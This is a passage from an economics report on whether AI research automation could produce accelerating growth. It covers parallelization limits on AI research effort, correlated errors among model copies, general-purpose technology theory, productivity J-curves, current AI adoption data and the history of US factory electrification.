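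The result depends mainly on how fast AI effort grows. With λ back at 0.75, doubling β to 4.8 would still give about 150 years of progress at today's rate within the decade. If effort only doubled every year instead of growing fivefold, the decade would yield about 80 years of progress. The result also requires λ to stay at 0.75 while effort rises ten-million-fold, but the parameters were estimated from a period when American research effort rose only 23-fold.

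A note in the paper, which credits Trammell with the point, shows how much depends on λ being constant. If the pace of progress instead rises with the logarithm of effort, with units chosen so that 1 per cent more effort still speeds up progress by 0.75 per cent today, small changes in effort have nearly the same effect as in the standard equation. But a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth only from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times faster, whereas with a constant λ it would be about 180,000 times faster. Neither figure allows for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on the logarithmic assumption the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

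### The ceiling on usable effort

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has since built a model around this objection. In the standard equation, enough researchers can push technology forward at any speed. He finds this implausible and gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to identify possible improvements, install and test them, and probably repeat this several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel, but somebody would have to develop the simulator first.

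Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Usable research effort is the smaller of raw effort and the amount this technology can absorb. If a laboratory has 10,000 AI researchers but only 2,000 can work productively with its tools, another 10,000 would add nothing, while better tools could raise usable effort fivefold. He gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing at once.

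He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, because parallelization technology has improved fast enough. If he is right, even a perfect historical estimate of λ would describe only what happens when there are fewer researchers than could usefully work at once.

The model matters most if AI research increases the supply of AI researchers. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

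- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the standard prediction stands.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

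Suppose, for example, that λ and β are both 1 and raw effort rises with the square of the technology level, A. Without a ceiling, each doubling of technology doubles its growth rate. If the ceiling rises only as A^1.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. If the ceiling rises in proportion to A, the growth rate doesn't change.

So historical estimates of r can rule out an explosion more easily than they can establish one. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown, self-improvement on a fixed stock of computing will not take off in either model. If they have improved faster, the standard model predicts a takeoff, but in Trammell's model a takeoff also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied.

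Trammell names two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. One is that experiments take time and often depend on earlier results. If each experiment in a series lasts ten days and nobody can design the next until the previous one has finished, the series can include 36 experiments a year, whether the laboratory has a hundred agents or a million. More computing lets the laboratory run more series at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment.

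A laboratory can't avoid this by trying every possibility at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

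The other reason is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they spread out over different promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Better organisation can let more agents work usefully at once, even if no single experiment runs faster, but how to organise a million of them is itself a research problem.

### Copies of the best researcher

Crowding might be less severe among AI researchers than among human ones. A growing profession eventually has to recruit less able people, whereas a laboratory could copy its best AI researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. Research's share of the workforce tripled from the 1960s onwards. Ekerdt and Wu can't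 observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. People who moved from research to other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin between research and other work were less able than the average researcher.

A decline in researchers' average ability can look like crowding. Suppose the number of researchers triples and their average ability halves. Effective effort rises only 1.5-fold, so an estimate based on headcount would give a λ of about 0.37 even if nobody had duplicated anyone else's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu as showing that about half of the apparent crowding effect comes from declining ability, and conclude that λ would be closer to 1 for AI.

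This stretches the finding somewhat. Ekerdt and Wu's model contains no duplication, so λ is 1 by assumption. In the model, the falling average ability of researchers makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Correcting for this raises the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85-fold, which is equivalent to lowering β and would raise r for the American economy from about 0.3 to nearly 0.6. Research effort here is also already measured in hours adjusted for quality, so copying an excellent researcher increases it but doesn't prevent the copies from all doing the same work.

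Shared memory is a better reason to expect a high λ. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of education, and can read one another's code and experiment logs. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when research shifts from humans to machines. But the number of AI researchers could keep growing and might reach the new limit too.

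A λ above 1 would require more than this, because each agent would have to become more productive when others joined. Specialisation might have that effect in a small team, if one agent could take over all the testing and do it better than the rest, but the effect seems unlikely to continue from ten thousand agents to ten million. New AI researchers also don't need to be trained individually, since one training run serves every copy. That lowers the cost of adding researchers but doesn't push λ above 1, because λ measures how progress responds to effort, regardless of its cost.

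Copies also share their mistakes. Trammell argues that this could slow research even if every copy of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as clever as Einstein. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein resisted the theory that Bohr helped develop, and his copies presumably would have too.

Suppose the errors of any two copies of an AI model have a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly low. Averaging the judgements of ten copies is then about as accurate as averaging those of five independent ones. A hundred copies are about as accurate as nine independent ones, and no number of copies is more accurate than ten. This calculation applies when the copies all judge the same question, such as which line of research looks most promising, but not when they divide up separate tasks.

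Identical agents that don't communicate may all begin with the same plan. In the field with 100 promising ideas, a thousand such agents might test only one, while a thousand people choosing at random would test nearly all 100. With a shared list, the agents could divide the ideas among themselves, probably with less argument than a human team. So copying could make λ either lower or higher than it is for people. Trammell considers the lack of variety among today's AIs a severe limitation, but expects that developers will eventually make AI teams think more diversely than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

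### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI developers have already run very large teams of AI agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of nonstop work by one agent.

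The 10,000-agent result shows that a very large team can solve a single hard problem, but we can't estimate λ from it without a smaller team for comparison. If 1,000 of the same agents had tried the problem, they would have needed about 37 days (ten times as long) if λ were 1, about 21 days if it were 0.75, and about 6 days if it were 0.2. The 10,000-agent result is consistent with all three values. Most of the agents may have been exploring useful alternatives, or a few hundred may have done nearly all the work that mattered.

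It is also a single success, and people hear less about large teams that fail. The agents' starting point is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, the 88 hours leave out an important part of the research. A computer could also check the finished proof, which makes combining the work of thousands of agents much easier than in a field like biology.

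Measuring λ requires changing only the number of agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each makes in a fixed period. If every group starts from the same point and the period is short, ideas don't have time to get much harder to find, so the results mainly reflect crowding rather than β. The experimenters could see at what size extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and repeat the experiment to see how far that point moves, which would measure how quickly the ceiling rises.

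For example, they might give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents one day each. If the improvement grew 5.6-fold at each step, λ would be 0.75. If it grew 5.6-fold at the first step and hardly at all at the second, adding agents would have stopped helping much somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Each agent would need the same amount of computing power for its experiments in every group. Otherwise, the larger groups might slow down for lack of chips.

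Trammell suggests using the NanoGPT "speedrun", a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a set level of accuracy in predicting text (METR 2026). By April 2026 AI agents had received credit for four of the recent records. The contest suits the purpose because the score is a single number and the public history gives a rough idea of how much human work each gain required. In a later analysis, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That estimate applies to the present level of difficulty and does not show how many people could do the work at once.

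Researchers might get some evidence from the speedrun's history by testing contestants' past improvements in different combinations. If most of the improvements work as well alone as with the others, a large team could have found them at the same time. If each helps only once the earlier ones are in place, contestants probably had to find them one after another, however many people or agents were looking.

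## How a general-purpose technology is supposed to compound

Estimates of r for a single field mostly leave out the technology's users. Electricity improved partly because builders of motors, trams and household appliances kept finding new uses for it, and their customers' electricity bills paid for better generators. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg formally modeled this kind of growth in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* The claim that gains from electricity or AI build on one another owes much to their paper.

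### The loop between a technology and its users

Their model has one core technology, such as the computer chip, and many industries that can use it. Progress runs in a loop:

1. Engineers improve the core technology, which makes inventing more worthwhile in the industries that use it. Once a chip is small enough to fit in an ear, for example, a maker of hearing aids has a reason to design a digital one.
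2. The users' inventions enlarge the market for the core technology, since every digital hearing aid needs a chip.
3. Chip makers can spread the cost of research over more sales, so another improvement pays, and the loop starts again.

Each side's inventions make the other side's more profitable, but that alone doesn't make the gains grow without limit. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in chips leads to enough extra sales to pay for another 5 per cent, which leads to another 2.5 per cent, and so on. Chips end up a little over 20 per cent better, roughly double the original improvement, and then the loop dies out. It would keep going by itself only if each improvement led to another at least as large, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument doesn't guarantee that. In the basic version of their model, both sides reach a point where neither would gain by investing more.

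They also conclude that firms will invest too little, because an inventor bears the whole cost of an invention but shares the benefit. Suppose a better chip would cost $60 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to its users. If the chip maker can collect only half of that value through its prices, it would lose $10 million, so it won't develop the chip. Users have the same problem with their own inventions, because the chip maker can charge them more once those inventions have made chips more valuable.

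Industries that share a core technology also depend on one another. Suppose ten industries each have a possible invention that costs $15 million and earns $10 million directly. Each invention also raises chip sales enough to pay for a better chip, which is worth $1 million to every one of the ten industries. If all ten invest, each gets $20 million, a profit of $5 million. But an industry that doesn't invest while the other nine do gets $9 million without spending anything. So none of them invests, although all would be better off if they all did.

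The investment also comes too late. A hearing-aid maker may wait until somebody sells a suitable chip, while the chip maker waits for signs that anyone would buy one. A large customer can end the wait by committing early to buy, as the American military and space programme did when semiconductors were new.

### Which technologies qualify

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg looked for technologies that are widespread, keep improving and prompt inventions elsewhere. The economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues use a longer list. In Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, a general-purpose technology has six characteristics:

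- It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers to design the chips for later computers.
- It makes possible many inventions outside that cluster, as electricity did for the computer.
- Some of those inventions change economic, social or political life.
- It has no close substitutes.
- People use it across most of the economy.
- It starts out crude and improves over a long period.

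The 2005 book *Economic Transformations* lists 24 general-purpose technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants. It includes technologies that do only one job, such as the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, if enough of the economy relies on them. Other scholars accept only three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution at most: steam, electricity and perhaps information technology.

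The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful. He points out that the cotton gin did one job and may have raised productivity a great deal, while the felt-tipped pen has countless uses and hardly matters. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for their histories to teach a general lesson. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen doesn't meet their definition because it has many close substitutes. They defend the long list because general-purpose technologies often develop with the help of others, as biotechnology does with computers, and nobody could study this if the list allowed only one per era. They admit that whether a technology qualifies is a matter of degree.

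Bekar and colleagues' defence of the label is reasonable, but it makes the label much less useful for forecasting. They leave economy-wide effects out of the definition so that they can ask when such effects occur. Their example is the laser, which meets all six of their criteria yet caused no great upheaval, because it fitted easily into existing shops, hospitals and observatories. Some economists instead define a general-purpose technology as one with a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. That definition can't help predict such an effect, because nobody can apply the label until the effect has appeared. On either definition, calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't mean growth has to speed up.

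It is also hard to tell early on which technologies will become general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells looked promising too, but engineers have not yet made them efficient enough for use across most of the economy.

### Sowing before reaping

A new general-purpose technology does little until other people have invented things to use with it. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, set out in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), this delay produces a regular cycle of growth. When a new technology arrives, firms put resources into developing the inputs it needs. Nobody can use those inputs yet, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Once enough of the inputs exist, firms switch to the new technology and growth speeds up. Then another technology arrives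 and the cycle repeats. In the sequel, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of smaller cycles followed by a period of sustained growth.

Such a cycle can be mistaken for lasting acceleration. Suppose a new general-purpose technology arrives every 25 years and eventually raises output by 20 per cent, but output stays flat for the first ten years. Growth then jumps from zero to about 1.2 per cent a year for the remaining 15. An observer who sees only the middle of the cycle might conclude that growth will keep rising, although it averages about 0.7 per cent a year over every cycle.

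The slow start isn't inevitable. According to Bekar and colleagues, a slowdown is unavoidable only in the early models that followed Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's, which economists designed to produce one. In later models, a general-purpose technology can renew growth without a slump or surge. That weakens the common argument that disappointing productivity today is a sign of large gains to come from AI.

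Part of the slump may be a measurement error. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note that a firm adopting a new technology has to train its workers, redesign its processes and develop new products, as well as buy equipment. This additional work creates lasting value, but official statistics record little of it as investment.

In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers make 100 machines a year. One year, ten of them stop making machines and work out how to reorganise the factory around computers. The factory makes only 90 machines, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But if the new organisation is worth as much as ten machines, the workers have produced as much as before. The next year all 100 return to making machines and turn out 110. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, which overstates the gain. The extra ten machines come from the new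 organisation, an asset that statisticians never counted, just as they might have come from an extra piece of equipment. If that asset accounts for all ten, total factor productivity, correctly measured, hasn't changed.

Measured productivity therefore follows a rough J shape, dipping and then rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the error in measured productivity growth disappears in the long run, once firms are adding to their hidden assets at a steady pace. So the J-curve can make growth look slower for some years and then faster for some years, but it can't produce permanent acceleration.

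Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they treat the extra $2 million as a sign of the training and reorganisation that accompanied the computers. After adjusting for hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software, they find that total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. That is substantial for an economy whose productivity normally grows by 1 or 2 per cent a year, but far from explosive.

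The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, which is questionable for AI. Furman (2026) notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If investors have become too optimistic about those companies, the method would count some of the overvaluation as hidden capital.

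A disappointing technology would also produce weak productivity figures. The economist Robert Gordon has argued that disappointing technology explains much of the slow growth since the mid-2000s. A J-curve looks the same as a disappointment until the upswing comes or fails to come, so the theory can explain a delay without showing that a boom will follow.

### Why a better research tool need not compound

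A general-purpose technology may also speed up research itself. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue that an invention in the method of invention brings a sustained increase in productivity growth by lowering the cost of research. In the idea production function, however, the increase is permanent only if β is zero.

Suppose a new instrument permanently doubles what a researcher can achieve, which doubles θ in the equation. Let λ be 1 and β be 3.1, and let research effort grow by about 3.9 per cent a year, enough to keep technology growing at 1.25 per cent. The instrument doubles that growth rate at once. But technology now reaches the harder ideas sooner, so growth slows again:

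| Years after the instrument arrives | Growth of technology per year | Technology level compared with no instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | the same |
| 10 | 1.9% | 9% higher |
| 25 | 1.5% | 17% higher |
| 50 | 1.3% | 22% higher |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 25% higher |

In the long run, doubling θ raises technology as much as doubling accumulated effort would. With the β of 0.2 for computer chips, technology would rise 32-fold, but growth would still return to its old rate. In this model, a microscope affects growth much as a light bulb does, but its effect takes decades to fade.

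Research tools can raise growth permanently only if they keep improving. At a β of 3.1, research productivity would need an extra doubling about every 22 years to add one percentage point to annual growth, on top of any gains from earlier tools. The estimates of β already include those earlier gains, because researchers acquired electron microscopes, computers and the internet during the decades when Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling.

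MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as their example of a tool that helped researchers without setting off runaway progress. A photocopier saves a scientist the time of copying out a paper, but the scientist still has to choose the paper and think about it. A laboratory with ten photocopiers per scientist would gain almost nothing from most of them. Engineers who design photocopiers presumably use them too, but a slightly better photocopier does very little to speed up the design of the next one.

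AI would have to differ from the photocopier in two ways. It would have to replace researchers rather than assist them, so that adding AI systems increases research effort even when the number of people stays the same. Research would also have to make those systems cheaper, faster or more capable, which would increase research effort further. If AI replaced every researcher but never improved, the world would gain a huge new workforce once, and growth would eventually fall back as it does after the instrument arrives. The supply of people would still limit progress if AI kept improving but people had to do an essential part of every project.

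Even then, growth would accelerate only if the extra effort outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each time technology doubled, the supply of AI research would have to grow more than 8.6-fold at the economy's β of 3.1, but only by about 15 per cent at the β of 0.2 for chips.

### What generative AI has done so far

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is probably both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. They call the evidence "suggestive". On how widely people already use it, surveys differ enormously:

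| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | March 2026 | Firms that use any kind of AI | 17% |
| McKinsey | November 2025 | Firms that use any kind of AI | 88% |
| Gallup | End of 2025 | American workers who have used AI at work | 50% |
| Gallup | End of 2025 | American workers who use it every day | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | American workers who use AI for at least some of their work | 21% |

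The two figures for firms differ partly because the surveys sample different kinds of firms. The Census Bureau uses a representative sample, which contains very few large corporations, while most of McKinsey's respondents come from large ones. Use is also concentrated in particular industries. In May 2026, about 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. AI has spread widely, but most people who use it at work don't yet use it daily.

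AI meets the other two criteria more clearly. ChatGPT was a follow-on invention, a simple way to talk to models that had previously required some programming. Since then developers have built coding assistants, agents that carry out whole tasks, and software that connects AI models to robots. The core technology has also improved quickly. Baily and colleagues report that a $299 graphics processor from 2024 does about 50 times as many calculations per second as a $349 one from 2007. They also report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024.

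Spending on AI doesn't look much like the shortage of investment that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg predicted. Furman puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, which is already more than was spent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. But this money pays for the core technology. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, users must also invent and reorganise, which many firms have hardly begun to do. Baily and colleagues warn that if demand falls short, the economy could end up with far more computing capacity than it needs, as has happened with earlier technologies.

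Their evidence that AI makes research more productive is thinner. They show that generative AI can repair imperfect images, analyse large bodies of text, simulate experiments and draft papers. They also report that patents related to AI rose by about half between 2018 and 2019 and stayed at that level, and that since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. The patents show that people are doing more research on AI, but not that AI is improving research. Sixty companies is a small number, and a company can mention AI without having discovered anything with it.

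Actual discoveries are better evidence. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say that AI already appears to be speeding up research. They cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the use of AlphaFold in biology and AI coding tools that help develop AI. Baily and colleagues question whether generative AI can uncover fundamental principles or merely applies a collection of rules of thumb. The Navier–Stokes solution makes that doubt hard to maintain for mathematics, although a proof doesn't show that AI can find new laws of nature.

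The history of computing is a further reason for caution. Baily and colleagues point out that engineers had the transistor and the basic design of the computer by the end of the 1940s, but productivity did not surge until about fifty years later. They add that present growth already includes the benefits of earlier digital technology, some of which may be fading. Generative AI might therefore need to contribute a good deal just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

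So far AI has contributed little that economists can measure. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, Furman estimates that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 per cent with the stock market boom included. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so much of the spending adds nothing to American output. These figures measure extra demand, which any large construction programme would create, and exclude what people achieve by using AI. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

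Furman gave a more specific estimate in July, reported in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. He estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American labour productivity growth since 2019. Productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, or about 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. Furman expects growth to reach about 2.5 per cent a year, and he dismisses the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

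He also described a J-curve across businesses. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used AI on any scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If the rest did the same, productivity could rise considerably even without better models.

Economists disagree about whether the upswing has already begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, sees a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent technology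 boom disappears after adjusting either for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now, since daily use of AI is still too limited to explain a doubling of growth across the whole economy. Even if Brynjolfsson is right that earlier investments in AI are now raising output, his theory implies that official figures now overstate productivity growth, because part of the new output comes from training and reorganisation that firms paid for earlier.

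## Electrification in the United States, 1880 to 1941

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to History News Network, he wanted to persuade economists that they could learn about information technology from the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In a longer essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, he wrote that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

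For a time, electricity's gains built on one another. Cheaper power encouraged factories to buy electricity and reorganise, and their purchases helped make power cheaper still. But the argument for super-linear progress also requires that growth kept accelerating after the factories had reorganised, or that electricity made invention itself easier.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

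In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this system restricted the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work had to travel back and forth across the building as a result. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took a third to three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in a room could stop.

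Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but little changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about 5,260 feet of shafting, or roughly 120 feet each. With this "group drive", a manager could switch off one department while the others kept working. Builders could also put workshops in separate wings, which long shafts had made awkward. Factories that switched to group drive typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

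The last step was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and needed no overhead shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that firms could build single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one end to the other.

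Saving energy was a minor part of the benefit of electric drive. Devine reports that fuel for power made up about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving in coal would have cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. Manufacturers who switched often reported 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from early enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and the average factory may have gained less. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

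### Why it took forty years

Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Unit drive spread later than these figures suggest, because many early motors turned line shafts that powered several machines.

One obstacle was the supply of electricity. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919, electric utilities supplied 57 per cent. Utilities had adopted alternating current, which they could send over long distances, and steam turbines, which became cheaper per unit of power as they grew larger. David and Wright also credit state regulation, which largely freed utilities from town governments and made it easier to raise money for regional networks. After 1914–1917, the price of electricity fell substantially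 relative to other prices.

Factories helped bring that price down. A utility that sold electricity for lighting had idle generators during the day, so it could run factory motors at little extra cost. More customers also justified larger turbines. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and offering free engineering advice on how to use them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg later modelled this feedback between a core technology and its users.

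The machines were another obstacle because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full power at once, so a shared motor only had to handle their average load plus a safety margin. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's maximum load, and together they often needed five to seven times the shared motor's capacity. In the 1890s, most engineers recommended separate motors only for the largest machines.

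David and Wright's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory makes an item for $75 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $65, plus another $20 per item for the building and machines. A firm that needs a new factory anyway might well choose the electric one. But the owner of the old factory has already paid for it and will keep running it, because $75 is less than $85. So the better design spreads mainly when firms are building new factories, and they built many in the 1920s.

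Manufacturers also had to realise that electricity gave them a reason to rearrange their factories. Until the 1890s, most saw it only as a way to bring power to the factory. The choice between group and unit drive remained unsettled for decades, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Devine's figures for labour and capital separately show the same break:

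| Period | Share of factory power from electric motors at the start | Growth in output per hour worked, per year | Change in output per unit of capital over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | Under 5% | 1.3% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% | 1.1% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% | 5.6% | +52% |
| 1929–1937 | 78% | 2.0% | +21% |

The last column is unusual because output per worker and output per unit of capital both rose in the 1920s. Factories often raise output per worker by buying more machinery, and output per unit of capital then tends to fall, as it did before 1919. David and Wright argue that electrification should raise both, because it removed heavy shafting, allowed lighter buildings and moved more material through the same plant. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, whereas it had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified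 more also tended to get more output from their capital.

The surge was also broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups between the 1910s and the 1920s. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. A few successful new industries, such as car making, can't account for this pattern.

The electric share of factory power doesn't explain when productivity surged, though. The share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s, but productivity surged only in the 1920s. David and Wright argue that firms used the later motors differently, with unit drive in purpose-built plants. This is plausible, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, textbooks, the design of machines and the growth of utilities.

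His data on motor capacity offer some indirect support. For thirty years the power available to drive machinery grew at about the same pace as factories' total capital, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew 36 per cent more than capital did. Unit drive needs several times as much motor capacity as group drive, so we would expect such a jump if many factories were switching to unit drive.

The First World War makes the 1910s a poor baseline, because it disrupted production and may have delayed the rebuilding of factories. But the surge remains if we leave out the war years. David and Wright calculate that output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Some of the gains of the 1920s might still have come earlier if the war hadn't postponed investment.

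David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. More than a million immigrants a year had come to the United States from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and laws in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

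Electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. A stoppage in a fast-moving electric plant was costly, so firms had more reason to keep reliable, experienced workers. Managers already redesigning a building could reorganise jobs at the same time. That makes it hard to say how much of the surge either electrification or higher wages would have produced alone.

A comparison with Britain suggests that higher wages alone would not have been enough to speed up productivity growth. Real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 per cent a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. Yet growth in manufacturing productivity sped up by about 5 percentage points in the United States and by only 1.3 in Britain. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of coping with high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who found it easier to keep learning new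 routines.

### How much credit electricity deserves

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) recalculates productivity for 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. It attributes more growth to the rising education of workers than earlier studies did, and so less to technology. Even so, manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.7 per cent a year in 1899–1909, 0.0 per cent in 1909–1919, 4.7 per cent in 1919–1929 and 2.3 per cent in 1929–1941.

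But manufacturing made up only about a quarter of the private economy. Productivity in the private economy as a whole grew by 1.63 per cent a year in the 1920s, and Bakker and colleagues attribute 0.23 percentage points of that growth, or about 14 per cent, to electricity. Electric utilities and makers of electrical machinery contributed 0.07 points through their own improvement. The other 0.16 points are estimated spillovers to factories that used electric motors.

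To estimate those spillovers, they compared 19 manufacturing industries. For each extra percentage point of growth in electric motor power per hour worked, an industry's productivity growth accelerated by an extra 0.19 percentage points. With so few industries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.37. That range would mean electricity accounted for between 5 and 24 per cent of the economy's productivity growth.

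Even that range may be too narrow, because comparing industries with one another can't detect a benefit that all of them shared, such as a general understanding of how to lay out a modern factory. According to the same calculation, an industry with no growth in motor power per hour would still have sped up by about 2.4 percentage points a year. Bakker and colleagues don't credit any of this common acceleration to electricity. Electricity may have caused some of it, but so may higher wages or the investment boom. If electricity had caused the whole acceleration in manufacturing, it would account for about 70 per cent of the economy's productivity growth in the 1920s instead of 14 per cent.

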